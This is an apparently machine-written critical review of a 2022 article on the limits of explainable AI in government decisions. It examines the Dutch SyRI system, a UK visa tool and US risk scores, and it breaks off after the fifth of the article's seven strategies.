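# "The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI" by Hans de Bruijn, Martijn Warnier and Marijn Janssen

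## The article, the idea of explainable AI and the three government cases

In *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (2022), Hans de Bruijn, Martijn Warnier and Marijn Janssen argue that governments will often fail to win public acceptance for decisions made with an algorithm, even if they explain the algorithm well. They advise officials to work on the legitimacy of the decision and the process behind it, and to treat explaining the algorithm as at most one part of that work.

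All three are professors at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. De Bruijn, who studied law and political science, holds a chair in governance. Warnier, a computer scientist by training, is professor of complex system design, and Janssen is professor of ICT and governance. After a short technical review, their article is mostly about politics and trust. The journal Government Information Quarterly published it online on 30 December 2021 and in volume 39, issue 2, in 2022. An earlier Dutch version appeared in the journal Bestuurskunde in 2020, under a title that translates as "Transparency and explainable artificial intelligence: limitations and strategies".

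### What it means to explain an algorithm

Explainable AI (XAI) usually means methods that make the output of an AI system understandable to people. De Bruijn and colleagues trace the field to work on expert systems in the early 1990s. An expert system is a collection of if-then rules that programmers write from a specialist's knowledge. Explaining its output takes little extra work, because the system can print a trace of the rules it applied, in order, with the facts that triggered each one.

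In an invented example, a municipality refuses a rent allowance to a woman who lives alone and has €12,000 in savings. The trace from an expert system would read: "household of one; savings limit for one person €10,000; savings above the limit; refuse." She can check each line against her bank statement and the law, so she knows which line to dispute.

Now suppose the municipality instead trains a neural network on fifty thousand past applications. During training, a computer adjusts a very large number of weights until the network's outputs match the past decisions. The network then takes the woman's application as a row of numbers, performs a series of multiplications and additions, and outputs "refuse". The municipality could print all of that arithmetic, but no step in it corresponds to a savings limit. Nobody wrote such a rule, though the network may have learned something close to it,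 or something else that tends to go with high savings, such as age.

The remaining option is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the output afterwards. Analysts can change one input at a time and see how the output changes, or they can fit a simple rule that imitates the network. Suppose the rule "refuse above €10,000 in savings" agrees with the network on 95 applications out of 100. The rule gives a false account of the other five, and the woman can't tell whether hers is one of them. Babic and Cohen (2023), in the Minnesota Law Review, call explanation algorithms of this kind "insincere-by-design". They contrast them with interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to read directly but may perform worse. In their technical review, de Bruijn and colleagues treat "interpretable machine learning" as little more than another name for XAI, so they hardly discuss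 the choice between post-hoc explanation and an interpretable model there.

Explanations also differ in what they cover. A model-centric explanation describes the network as a whole, for example, that savings and recent changes of address affect the outcome most across all applications. A city council or an auditor can use that. A subject-centric explanation concerns one person, for example, that this applicant would have received the allowance with €9,400 in savings. Recourse algorithms search for changes that would alter a person's outcome, and de Bruijn and colleagues consider them promising but not ready for large-scale use. One kind of explanation doesn't provide the other, so the woman could learn exactly what would have reversed her refusal without learning whether the network treats older people worse.

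The article defines XAI as "the extent to which AI outcomes are insightful for the general public". In technical usage, XAI is a set of methods, and the audience may be an engineer, a doctor or an auditor. De Bruijn and colleagues instead define it as a degree of success with the general public, which is a hard audience. A method that served auditors perfectly but gave the public no insight would not meet this definition. This makes failure easier to find and builds part of the conclusion into the term. The article also uses the term inconsistently, elsewhere treating XAI as a research field or a technique that officials deploy.

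### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

The article bases its argument on three government systems. SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (system risk indication), was a Dutch tool for finding likely fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that ended SyRI, gives the fullest account of how it worked. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment for a project. They could then supply data from 17 categories, including work, fines, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside the list.

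A processing agency replaced names with codes and ran the linked files against a risk model. The model assigned points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer indicators, and dropped every case with a total below a fixed cut-off. One example of an indicator in the legislative history is having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. The agency then restored the names in the remaining cases, and analysts at the labour inspectorate reviewed those cases. The output was a risk report, a notice that a person or company deserved investigation. The authorities had no duty to tell the person about it.

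De Bruijn and colleagues write that SyRI led to entire neighbourhoods being identified as potentially fraudulent, but according to the judgment, officials picked the neighbourhoods first. All of them were so-called problem districts, and SyRI then flagged people, companies or addresses inside them. Much of the stigma the claimants complained of therefore came from a human choice made before the algorithm ran, and explaining the algorithm would not have addressed it.

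The claimants were a coalition of civil-liberties groups, joined by the trade union confederation FNV. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Philip Alston, the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned the court of threats to human rights, especially for the poorest. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that residents of two Rotterdam neighbourhoods protested in 2019 and that the mayor stopped the project there over doubts about its legal basis. It also reports that the newspaper de Volkskrant revealed that SyRI had not detected a single fraudster.

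On 5 February 2020 the court declared the legal basis of SyRI non-binding because it breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim. They objected that the law was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", that it made a great deal of data available without a strict enough test of need, and that no independent party reviewed each project as a whole beforehand. De Bruijn and colleagues submitted their article thirteen months later but do not mention the ruling. They fault SyRI for violating the presumption of innocence, but the court did not examine the Convention's fair-trial article, which contains that presumption.

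De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen also describe SyRI's models as "black-boxed AI". The State told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree to compare existing files, without deep learning or self-learning. The judges could not check this because the State kept the model and its indicators secret, arguing that citizens would otherwise adjust their behaviour. They assumed that no deep learning was in use, but noted that the law left room for it. Officials could revise the model after feedback on earlier reports, which is different from an algorithm retraining itself.

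A decision tree with a points total is about as easy to explain as algorithms get, but the State declined to explain it. De Bruijn and colleagues present SyRI as a case where explanation was possible and society contested the approach anyway. Explanation probably was possible, but the public never received one, so the case can't show how people would have responded to it. If anything, the ruling suggests that explanation mattered, because the judges held that they could not find the intrusion proportionate without insight into the model or other safeguards to make up for the lack of it.

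### The British visa tool

From 2015 the UK Home Office used software called the Streaming Tool to sort visa applications. David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, observed it in use and described the process in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (2020). An assistant typed in the applicant's data, the tool rated the application red, amber or green for risk, and an officer granted or refused the visa. Nationality affected the rating, and a manager had to validate any proposed decision that went against it. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account from the challengers' own barristers, people with "suspect" nationalities received higher risk scores, closer scrutiny and longer waits.

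Officials defended the tool by saying that humans made the final decision. De Bruijn and colleagues doubt this, since caseworkers may stop thinking critically once a machine has sorted the applications. Bolt's findings partly support them. He was confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically, but less sure that anyone was assessing each green one on its merits. Staff in Croydon, the hub for visitor visas, put the grant rate for green applications at 99.5 per cent. Bolt urged the department to "demystify" the tool. The Home Office was wary that unscrupulous applicants would exploit fuller disclosure, which is close to the reason the Dutch State had given.

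The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaigning charity, and the legal non-profit Foxglove then went to court. They argued that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational at common law, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool pending a redesign. In the letter, quoted in Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*, they promised equality and data-protection assessments and a new process by 30 October. Use of the tool was to end on 7 August, before any hearing, so no judge ruled on the discrimination claim. The Home Office said it did not accept the allegations, in a statement carried in Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after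 legal challenge* (2020).

De Bruijn and colleagues describe the tool in the present tense, more than a year after its withdrawal. They also call it AI, but there is little evidence for that. Bolt's summary describes a third version of a tool into which staff entered data by hand, and mentions no model that learned from its own results. It is unclear whether machine learning played any part in setting the ratings.

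Even so, the British case supports the article's argument better than the Dutch one does. The challengers knew that nationality raised the tool's risk score, and that was what they objected to. A fuller explanation would have given them more to use in court.

### The American risk scores

De Bruijn and colleagues describe the third case as one system, built by a commercial company to give judges objective information about whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to return to court. They write that it leaves out race, gender, employment and place of residence but still rates black defendants as higher risks, that it learns from its own decisions, and that its algorithm is proprietary. No single tool in their sources fits this description, which merges two tools.

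De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen cite *Judges Now Using Artificial Intelligence to Rule on Prisoners*, a VOA Learning English news story for language learners, as their source on how the system works. The story is about the Public Safety Assessment, which judges in New Jersey and elsewhere use to decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. Their source on the racial disparity is *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), in which the non-profit newsroom ProPublica examined a commercial product from Northpointe.

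| | The article's single system | Public Safety Assessment | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Commercial company | Laura and John Arnold Foundation | Northpointe, a for-profit company |
| What goes in | No race, gender, employment or residence | Nine factors, including age, criminal history and the pending charge; no race, gender, employment or residence | Scores drawn from 137 questions; education and employment count |
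| Calculation | Proprietary | Open to inspection, according to the foundation | Proprietary |
| Racial disparity | Found by a study | Not the subject of that study | Found by ProPublica; the company disputes it |

The COMPAS finding was contested. ProPublica reported that, after controlling for criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher risk score for any future crime, and 77 per cent more likely for violent crime. White defendants were more often wrongly labelled low risk. Northpointe, now trading as equivant, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that these error statistics did not account for the two groups' different reoffending rates, and that it found no racial bias when it analysed the same data.

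An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could have a case. There are two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second go on to reoffend. The score labels 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high risk, and in each group 60 per cent of those labelled high risk reoffend. A high score therefore means the same thing in both groups, which is the kind of equality the company pointed to. But 24 of the 50 people in the first group who did not reoffend were labelled high risk, or 48 per cent, compared with 8 of 80 in the second group, or 10 per cent. ProPublica was looking at this kind of error. Even a clear explanation of the formula cannot settle which kind of equality a court should want. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an important error in the datasets that ProPublica had built to study reoffending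 within two years.

Merging the two scores undermines one of the article's points. De Bruijn and colleagues use the case to show that leaving out race, employment and residence creates a false impression of objectivity, because other variables carry the same information. That may well be true in general, but ProPublica found the skew in a score that did use employment, and it did not study the one that omitted it.

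The claim that explanations become obsolete as an algorithm keeps learning is less well supported, because none of the three cases is shown to be an example of it. The article uses the American case to illustrate the claim, but VOA Learning English describes researchers who used computers to analyse thousands of past court cases and a tool that then scores defendants. It doesn't describe a tool that goes on learning from its own decisions. SyRI was a decision tree, according to the State, and Bolt's description of the visa tool gives no sign of self-learning. The claim could still hold for other systems.

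Distinguishing between the two American tools does support part of the article's argument. The Public Safety Assessment is the only one of the four systems whose maker said that anybody could inspect how it reached a score. Critics in the same VOA story still worried that judges would let the score replace their own judgment, and openness about the formula does not address that worry.

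## Why explaining an algorithm may not win acceptance

De Bruijn and colleagues give seven reasons why explanation falls short, which they call challenges and describe as intertwined. Some are limits of current techniques that better methods could remove, but others come from the audience or from politics, where better methods would help much less. The authors don't separate these two kinds, and several of their conclusions go further than their premises allow.

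### The seven challenges

The first obstacle on the list is lack of expertise. Most people can't follow how a model works, so officials simplify the explanation. The simplified version differs from the real calculation, and people still can't judge whether the decision was fair. How serious this problem is depends on how much people need to understand to use the explanation. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss explanations such as "you would have received the loan with $5,000 more income". Children develop the reasoning needed to follow such an explanation between the ages of five and twelve. Judging whether a model is reliable across a whole population does take statistical training, so Huang and Grote describe a division of labour in which experts test and audit the model and the public is assured that they have done so.

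Explanations can also be contested. Whoever translates a model into ordinary language chooses what to stress, and those choices may reflect political preferences, so other people can offer a rival explanation. The example in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* is weak, because leaving race out of a risk score is a choice about the model's inputs, not about how to explain it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence. It applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction for one person, using 12 input variables. One method gave the first variable a large share of the influence, while another put the most weight on the ninth. In a German credit dataset with 20 variables, it found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Each can be accurate, since each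 describes a change that would reverse the output. This ambiguity is a limit of post-hoc methods, and an agency with a political motive to defend its decision can exploit it by picking the least awkward explanation.

The challenge of changing data and decisions arises because some algorithms keep learning. Today's explanation may be wrong tomorrow, and even experts may not know what changed. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the risk model in that scandal adapted through a self-learning mechanism without meaningful human oversight, and it flagged non-Dutch nationals more often as possible fraudsters. But the difficulty of explaining such a model's decisions is mostly one of record-keeping, because past decisions become impossible to explain only if nobody keeps the old versions. An agency can store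 the version it used on 3 March with the applicant's data, and use both to explain that day's decision. It can also retrain the model once a year instead of continuously.

Agencies also combine data from many sources and pass them through several interacting algorithms, and de Bruijn and colleagues conclude that the result is "neither knowable nor explainable". That conclusion is too strong, because engineers can log each step's inputs and outputs. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) reports that many systems behind important public decisions lack such audit trails, but an agency can add them.

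Loops that run through the outside world are harder to deal with. In one of her examples, an algorithm wrongly rates a neighbourhood as high in crime, police patrol it more and make more arrests, and those arrests enter the training data as confirmation. Even if every calculation in the loop were clear, an explanation of any single prediction would miss the problem. Explaining an algorithm also doesn't explain the judgments of the people who use it. Busuioc cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which lay participants followed a risk score selectively, which led to higher risk predictions for black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

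Because an algorithm's decisions depend on context, it treats individuals differently, so a general explanation is little help to any one of them, while individual explanations multiply all the earlier difficulties. This is a real technical limit for neural networks. But de Bruijn and colleagues are wrong to infer from differing outcomes that algorithms "cannot be explained at a general level". A savings limit of €10,000, for example, produces different outcomes for different applicants, yet one sentence can explain them all. In support, they cite the United Nations' objection to treating poor people differently from rich people, but that is an objection to the policy and would apply however well officials explained the software.

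With wicked problems, the limits of explanation are political. The facts are ambiguous and people share no standard for judging a solution, so some will prefer a different answer from the algorithm's. This argument is sound, but the authors also claim that it is by definition impossible to explain something ambiguous. That confuses the problem with the algorithm's calculation, which can be explained even when the problem is ambiguous.

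In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, describes the algorithm that set British school grades when the pandemic prevented exams. It gave most weight to matching each school's grades from earlier years. This lowered the grades of the best pupils at weak schools, while small classes, common in private schools, escaped the adjustment. People can understand this and still be furious. The government's aim of preventing grade inflation conflicted with fairness to individual pupils, and it abandoned the results after a few days of uproar. Coyle argues that explainability can't resolve such conflicts. Politicians often leave aims vague so that people who disagree can support the same policy, but an algorithm needs an exact aim. She also writes that statisticians might have warned of the consequences if the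 government had stated its aim beforehand. Early explanation could therefore have been useful even without producing agreement.

The last challenge combines two claims. One is that an explanation may link inputs to an output in a way that the model does not. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin explains that this problem is built into post-hoc methods, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. She imagines a risk score that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race, an analyst could imitate the score fairly well with a rule about race, and so "explain" it by a variable it never uses. She thinks ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS.

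The other claim is that citizens can't tell whether officials use the algorithm they explain. De Bruijn and colleagues say that only regular audits can show this. They are right that someone has to check, but the problem has little to do with AI. It would also arise if officials scored people with a printed points table, although a citizen could then at least recompute her own score.

### Human officials and useful objections

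Several of these challenges also apply to human officials, and a challenge that applies equally to both can't show that algorithms are especially hard to explain. A caseworker's stated reasons may not be her real ones, her habits change over the years, and a colleague might decide the same file differently. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. This doesn't excuse opaque software, because a hidden bias in a single system can affect tens of thousands of decisions, while one caseworker's bias affects her own files, a point that Bordt and colleagues take from the European Commission.

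De Bruijn and colleagues also treat continued dispute as evidence that explanation has failed. Whether dispute shows failure depends on what the explanation was for. Huang and Grote distinguish justifying a model as a whole from two uses of explanation that concern individuals. Recourse means helping a person get a better decision next time, and contestability means giving her enough information to demand that officials revoke a decision they have already made.

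Suppose a municipality refuses a woman a rent allowance because it has recorded her savings as €12,000 when she has €2,000. Once she learns that her savings were the reason, she can appeal. An explanation that leads to such a dispute has served its purpose.

Huang and Grote are pessimistic about current counterfactual explanations, partly because these are an inefficient way to find errors in data. For example, if the municipality had recorded the wrong household size, a statement about savings might never lead the woman to the mistake. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions.

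### Transparency, trust and the grid

De Bruijn and colleagues write that advocates of XAI expect explanation to create transparency, and transparency to create trust and acceptance. They doubt that transparency creates trust, and cite Bannister and Connolly's research for the point that it can raise or lower trust. They also write that people who don't know how AI works will lack confidence in it. This fits poorly with the rest of their argument, since it suggests that knowing how AI works would increase confidence.

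One reason for the doubt, according to Bordt and colleagues, is that people come to trust a human expert over many encounters in which they can test what the expert tells them, and that the expert has a reputation to lose. Someone who receives a single refusal letter often cannot test it, and the sender may have little to lose by misleading her. Lower trust can also be the right response if people learn that a tool treats them unfairly.

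De Bruijn and colleagues classify decisions by politicization and impact to predict when explanation will fail. Politicization is the level of possible conflict and the chance that people will contest the outcome. Impact is how much the decision affects people. Their examples are law-enforcement priorities for high impact and a speeding fine for low impact.

| | Low impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
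| **High politicization** | IV: people suspect every decision and may come to see its impact as high; the case may shift to II | II: people take an interest, disagree about what is fair and probably distrust the explanation |
| **Low politicization** | III: few people want an explanation; simple rules are enough | I: people accept outcomes more easily, but a negative decision gives the loser a reason to politicize it |

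Cases can therefore move into quadrant II from two sides. The paper briefly mentions a refused subsidy as an example of the route from quadrant I. Suppose a ministry offers grants for insulating business premises and uses a model to rank 400 applications, with money for 150. The owner of a joinery firm is counting on €80,000, so the impact is high, but politicization is low because hardly anyone outside the trade has heard of the scheme. If she had received the grant, she would probably never have asked how the ranking worked.

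The ministry refuses her and explains that she would have succeeded with a projected energy saving of 20 per cent instead of 17. With €80,000 at stake, she has reason to look for a fault, and she complains that old rural buildings can't reach 20 per cent. Her trade association finds sixty members with the same grievance. A member of parliament accuses the ministry of favouring cities, and a newspaper takes up the story. The case is now in quadrant II. The model and the explanation haven't changed since the refusal, but many of the explanation's readers have already taken sides.

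De Bruijn and colleagues don't consider whether a good explanation could stop this early. If the owner compares the 17 per cent with her own survey and finds that the ministry misread it, officials can correct the decision before she calls anyone. If the figure is right and the ministry published the threshold before she applied, she may let the matter go. They also explain the loser's behaviour mainly by incentives, but some losers politicize a decision because it has wronged them. Amnesty International describes evictions and broken homes among families in the childcare benefit scandal.

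An official has to place a decision on the grid before announcing it, but De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen offer no way to measure politicization. Their definition includes the chance of contested outcomes, which is close to what the grid is supposed to predict. They put all three of their cases in quadrant II but say the cases may have started in other quadrants, so an analyst can fit almost any history to the grid afterwards. A fair test would fix the indicators of politicization in advance, such as how far supporters of different parties disagree about the policy in surveys, how often parliament has debated it, and what share of earlier refusals led to appeals. It would also require the analyst to predict how many cases will move into quadrant II, and how soon.

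The claim that people in quadrant II "will always find an argument for their distrust" has a similar problem. If it means that some argument is always available, nothing could refute it, and it applies equally to decisions made without a computer. It could instead mean that better explanations won't increase acceptance of politicized, high-impact decisions. Researchers could test that by randomly giving applicants a poor or a good explanation. If the good one reduced distrust, the claim would be false. Only the second reading would matter to an official deciding whether to pay for better explanations.

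### Interpretable models as the alternative

Busuioc, a public administration scholar at Leiden University, starts from some of the same problems but argues that public bodies should use neither secret nor uninterpretable algorithms for decisions with serious consequences for individuals. Her concern is accountability, which requires officials to provide information, justify what they did and face possible consequences. If nobody can understand the model, officials cannot justify decisions based on it, and redress becomes very hard to get. She cites the case of a defendant whose sentence included six years in prison. The judge had referred to the defendant's COMPAS score at sentencing, although neither the court nor the defendant knew how it was calculated. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found no breach of due process.

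Her advice is practical only if interpretable models are accurate enough. De Bruijn and colleagues assume that more complex models are more accurate, and Coyle, in the Brookings article, also expects a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. But for tables of meaningful entries, the kind of data that fill government files, there is good evidence that any trade-off is small. Busuioc points to models with two or three variables that predict reoffending as well as COMPAS does with 137. Rudin describes one with three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes. Short models also leave less room for clerical error. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, more than half of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

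More recent work mostly supports this position. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off between interpretability and performance. They tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but did not compare them with black boxes. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into categories, so an agency would have to try several. The leading models for tabular data are now opaque. But Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, rebuilt the final stage of such models so that every prediction is a visible weighted average of known cases, and the rebuilt models performed about as well on 55 datasets. An inspector could see which cases counted, though not fully why the model weighted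 them as it did.

However, calling a model "interpretable" can be an overstatement. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, John (2025) urges caution about models that calculate a separate contribution for each variable and add them up. Different sets of contributions can yield the same predictions, so a chart of age's contribution may be only one of several that fit equally well.

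De Bruijn and colleagues recommend simple rule-based systems only for quadrant III, where little is at stake and few people want an explanation. Busuioc recommends almost the opposite, wanting understandable models where the stakes are high and worrying least about routine, low-stakes uses. De Bruijn and colleagues never argue that a simple model would be unsuitable for a high-impact decision. They say only that governments often use data-driven AI for politicized, high-impact decisions because these might be hard to automate any other way.

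The argument of de Bruijn and colleagues implies that an interpretable model would largely close the gap between the explanation and the calculation, and would leave officials less room to choose a convenient account. But it would not bring people to agree on what is fair, and a plain rule can give opponents a clearer target, as nationality did in the British visa tool. Busuioc accepts much of this. She regards the choice between competing notions of fairness as political and wants public bodies to debate it before anyone builds the model. Their goals still differ, because de Bruijn and colleagues want citizens to accept decisions and Busuioc wants citizens to be able to challenge them. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk goes further than Busuioc and argues that explanation should help the public scrutinize those who hold power.

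Amsterdam tried something close to Busuioc's advice when screening welfare applications, a task de Bruijn and colleagues would presumably place in quadrant II. From April to August 2023, the city piloted Slimme Check ("smart check"), a model that selected applications to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports, it was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model of the kind John discusses. Investigators could ask people it flagged for bank statements or visit their homes. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model showed which data led to each flag and that officials sought advice from a council of citizens and interest groups. According to a summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city wanted a fair and ethical algorithm and did not set out to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Knowing which data led to a flag could help an applicant correct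 a mistake in her file, but it would not settle whether the city should use an algorithm to pick welfare applicants for investigation.

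## The seven strategies and how each would work

De Bruijn and colleagues say officials can use the seven strategies instead of explainable AI or alongside it, and advise combining several. They say the strategies do not each address a particular challenge, but most ease some challenges much more than others, and each can fail in its own way.

### Explaining the decision

Under the first strategy, officials focus on explaining the decision rather than the algorithm. For example, a judge who receives a risk score must tell the parties and the public which considerations led to her verdict, and the score alone is not a sufficient reason. She therefore has to obtain a proper explanation of the score or disregard it, wholly or partly. De Bruijn and colleagues hope that this requirement will make officials more critical of their software. The strategy also makes lack of expertise less of a problem,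 because people can follow ordinary reasons without knowing how a model works.

The American case suggests that the incentive can also work the other way. According to the paper, judges there may ignore the score but should justify departing from it, so a busy judge saves effort by agreeing with the score. Similarly, a manager had to validate any British visa decision that went against the tool's rating. A duty to give reasons encourages scrutiny only if it also applies to officials who follow the algorithm.

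European administrative law already contains such a duty. *What's in the Box?* (2021) compares it across Denmark, Germany, France, the UK, EU law and European human rights law. Its example is a Danish parent who claims compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. A municipality that refuses the claim must state which facts about the illness mattered and why they don't meet the statute's requirements. It doesn't have to explain how the caseworker's brain reached the decision, and by the chapter's reasoning it doesn't have to describe a model's mathematics either. The chapter proposes an "administrative Turing test", which would allow algorithmic decisions only if a human can't immediately tell them from human ones.

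The comparison with neurons goes too far. If a model counted the parent's nationality against the claim, that would be more like a caseworker's motive than her neurons, and the refusal letter could give flawless legal reasons without mentioning nationality. The proposed test would miss this because it checks only whether the decision looks like a human's. Danish law requires a truthful explanation, but someone has to examine the model to know whether the explanation is true.

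Newer European law requires more. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case (C-203/22) in which an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an understandable explanation of how the credit agency had actually used the personal data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. This right, under the General Data Protection Regulation, applies to automated decisions, so it may not cover a decision that an official really makes.

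Article 86 of the EU AI Act is closer to the first strategy. If an authority bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects someone, that person can ask the authority to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which the right depends.

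A duty to explain decisions does little for people whom an algorithm only selects for investigation, as SyRI did.

### Negotiated algorithms

The second strategy involves the public and interested parties in the design. They discuss with the experts which variables the algorithm should use, which decisions it may make and how humans stay in control. The agency can then publish the main choices. This could make explanations less contested, because people who have debated a variable know why it is there and have less reason to suspect officials of inventing a justification afterwards.

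De Bruijn and colleagues write that in this process "a consensus needs to be reached". But people share no standard for judging wicked problems, so consensus is least likely where governments most need acceptance. A group that rejects any automated screening of welfare applicants has no reason to help choose the variables. Partial agreement is more realistic. People who disagree about how hard to pursue fraud might still agree to exclude nationality as a variable, or to forbid automatic refusals. Even then, representatives may accept terms that the people they speak for later reject.

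How much the wider public cares about such negotiations is a separate matter. König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, surveyed more than 3,000 Germans in two studies. Each respondent made ten choices between two versions of an algorithm, and could also reject both. In the first study the algorithm predicted burglaries, and the second added one that predicted skin cancer. The versions differed in four ways:

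- **Stakeholders:** they had no part, gave their opinions, or had to give consent.
- **Transparency:** only the software company understood the algorithm, the agency using it also had insight, or independent experts tested it thoroughly.
- **Effectiveness:** the algorithm caught, for example, 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 burglaries.
- **Cost:** each household paid €6, €12 or €18 a year.

Respondents liked transparency and stakeholder involvement, but they would give up expert testing for an extra 4 to 6 percentage points of effectiveness. Requiring stakeholders' consent made an algorithm no more popular than asking for their opinions. On this evidence, an agency that moves from consultation to real negotiation gains little extra approval from the general public.

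The study doesn't test how negotiation affects the people who take part, because respondents only read about involvement as one of four features. Respondents also learned how many burglaries the algorithm would catch, but not how often it would send police to the wrong street. For a fraud model, the rate of such false alarms matters a great deal to innocent people. König and colleagues caution that people whom an algorithm has harmed may judge differently.

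Acceptance of an algorithm may also depend less on its features than on who uses it. *Algorithms in the public sector*, by the same team (Wenzelburger, König and colleagues), found that acceptance depended much more on trust in the organisation and on the personal importance of the problem than on the algorithm's performance. A ministry that people distrust may therefore gain little from a well-negotiated model.

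### Explaining the design process

Under the third strategy, the agency explains how people made the algorithm. It states who took part and in what role, which issues they debated, how they handled disagreement and uncertainty, and why they chose as they did. De Bruijn and colleagues want a record of the steps and arguments that led to decisions, not minutes of every discussion. Citizens need little technical knowledge to notice, for example, that nobody representing tenants attended the meetings on a rent-allowance model.

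De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen compare one product of this process to the leaflet in a box of medicine. Experts on crime, reoffending and bias in sentencing would help develop a risk score, then write an overview of its risks and instructions for its use. In an invented example, the developers might warn judges that they had few defendants over 60 in their data, and that a score for someone that age deserves little weight.

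This would be useful, but it differs from explaining the process. A medicine leaflet covers side effects and doses, with little about how the drug was designed. Patients have reason to believe the leaflet because companies must run trials and a regulator checks the results. Without similar checks, readers of an algorithm's leaflet would have to take its developers' word. In politicized cases, a record of the design process also shows opponents which objections the agency heard and overruled, which is good for accountability but may not increase acceptance.

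### Regulators and review committees

The fourth strategy provides some of those checks. De Bruijn and colleagues propose regulators with the authority to audit algorithms and develop rules. They also propose review committees inside agencies as a counterweight to developers and users. An auditor with access to the running system can compare it with the published description, which addresses the challenge that citizens can't tell whether officials use the algorithm they explain. The public also needs less expertise, because specialists do the checking.

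A committee can act as a counterweight only if it can see the model and make officials change or stop it. De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen consider social security a promising field because it already has professional agencies, client groups, researchers and advocates. But SyRI operated in that field without an independent review of each project as a whole. The existing institutions made a difference only when some of them went to court, because judges had power over the system that an advisory committee lacks.

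Audits may also be effective without winning public approval. König and colleagues found that respondents valued thorough testing by independent experts no more than the agency's own general insight into the algorithm. An official who wants acceptance might conclude that audits aren't worth the money, but someone who wants fewer wrongful decisions would see public opinion as a poor guide to how much auditing an agency needs.

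### Competing algorithms

The fifth strategy is to run several algorithms on the same case, ideally ones trained by different teams on independently collected data. If the results agree, officials have some reason to think they are correct; if not, a human takes over. Unlike the first four strategies, this one is mainly a way to find errors. It can show officials that a decision is doubtful, but it does not explain the decision.

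How well it works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer yes or no in 1,000 cases, and each is wrong in 100 of them. If their errors are independent, the second model will also be wrong in about a tenth of the cases the first gets wrong, or 10 cases. If they share a flaw, they might both be wrong in 60.

| Outcome in 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Shared flaw |
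|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Models disagree, human decides | 180 | 80 |
| Models agree | 820 | 920 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

The models with the shared flaw agree in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 82 per cent for the others, but six times as many errors pass without a human looking at them. They still look more reliable to an official who sees only the rate of agreement, and they leave less work for humans.

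De Bruijn and colleagues acknowledge that several algorithms might all be wrong and create false trust. This is a serious risk in government, because separate teams often have to use the same records. Two crime models that both use police arrests will both reflect the habits of the police. An agency could test for this by having people investigate a random sample of the cases where the models agree. In a sample of 200, it should find about two errors if the models fail independently, and about 13 if they share this flaw.

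Even independent models have limited value for wicked problems. Two models may both indicate that a family is likely to have received too much benefit, but the council still has to decide whether to investigate the family or send it a letter offering help.

### Value-sensitive algorithms

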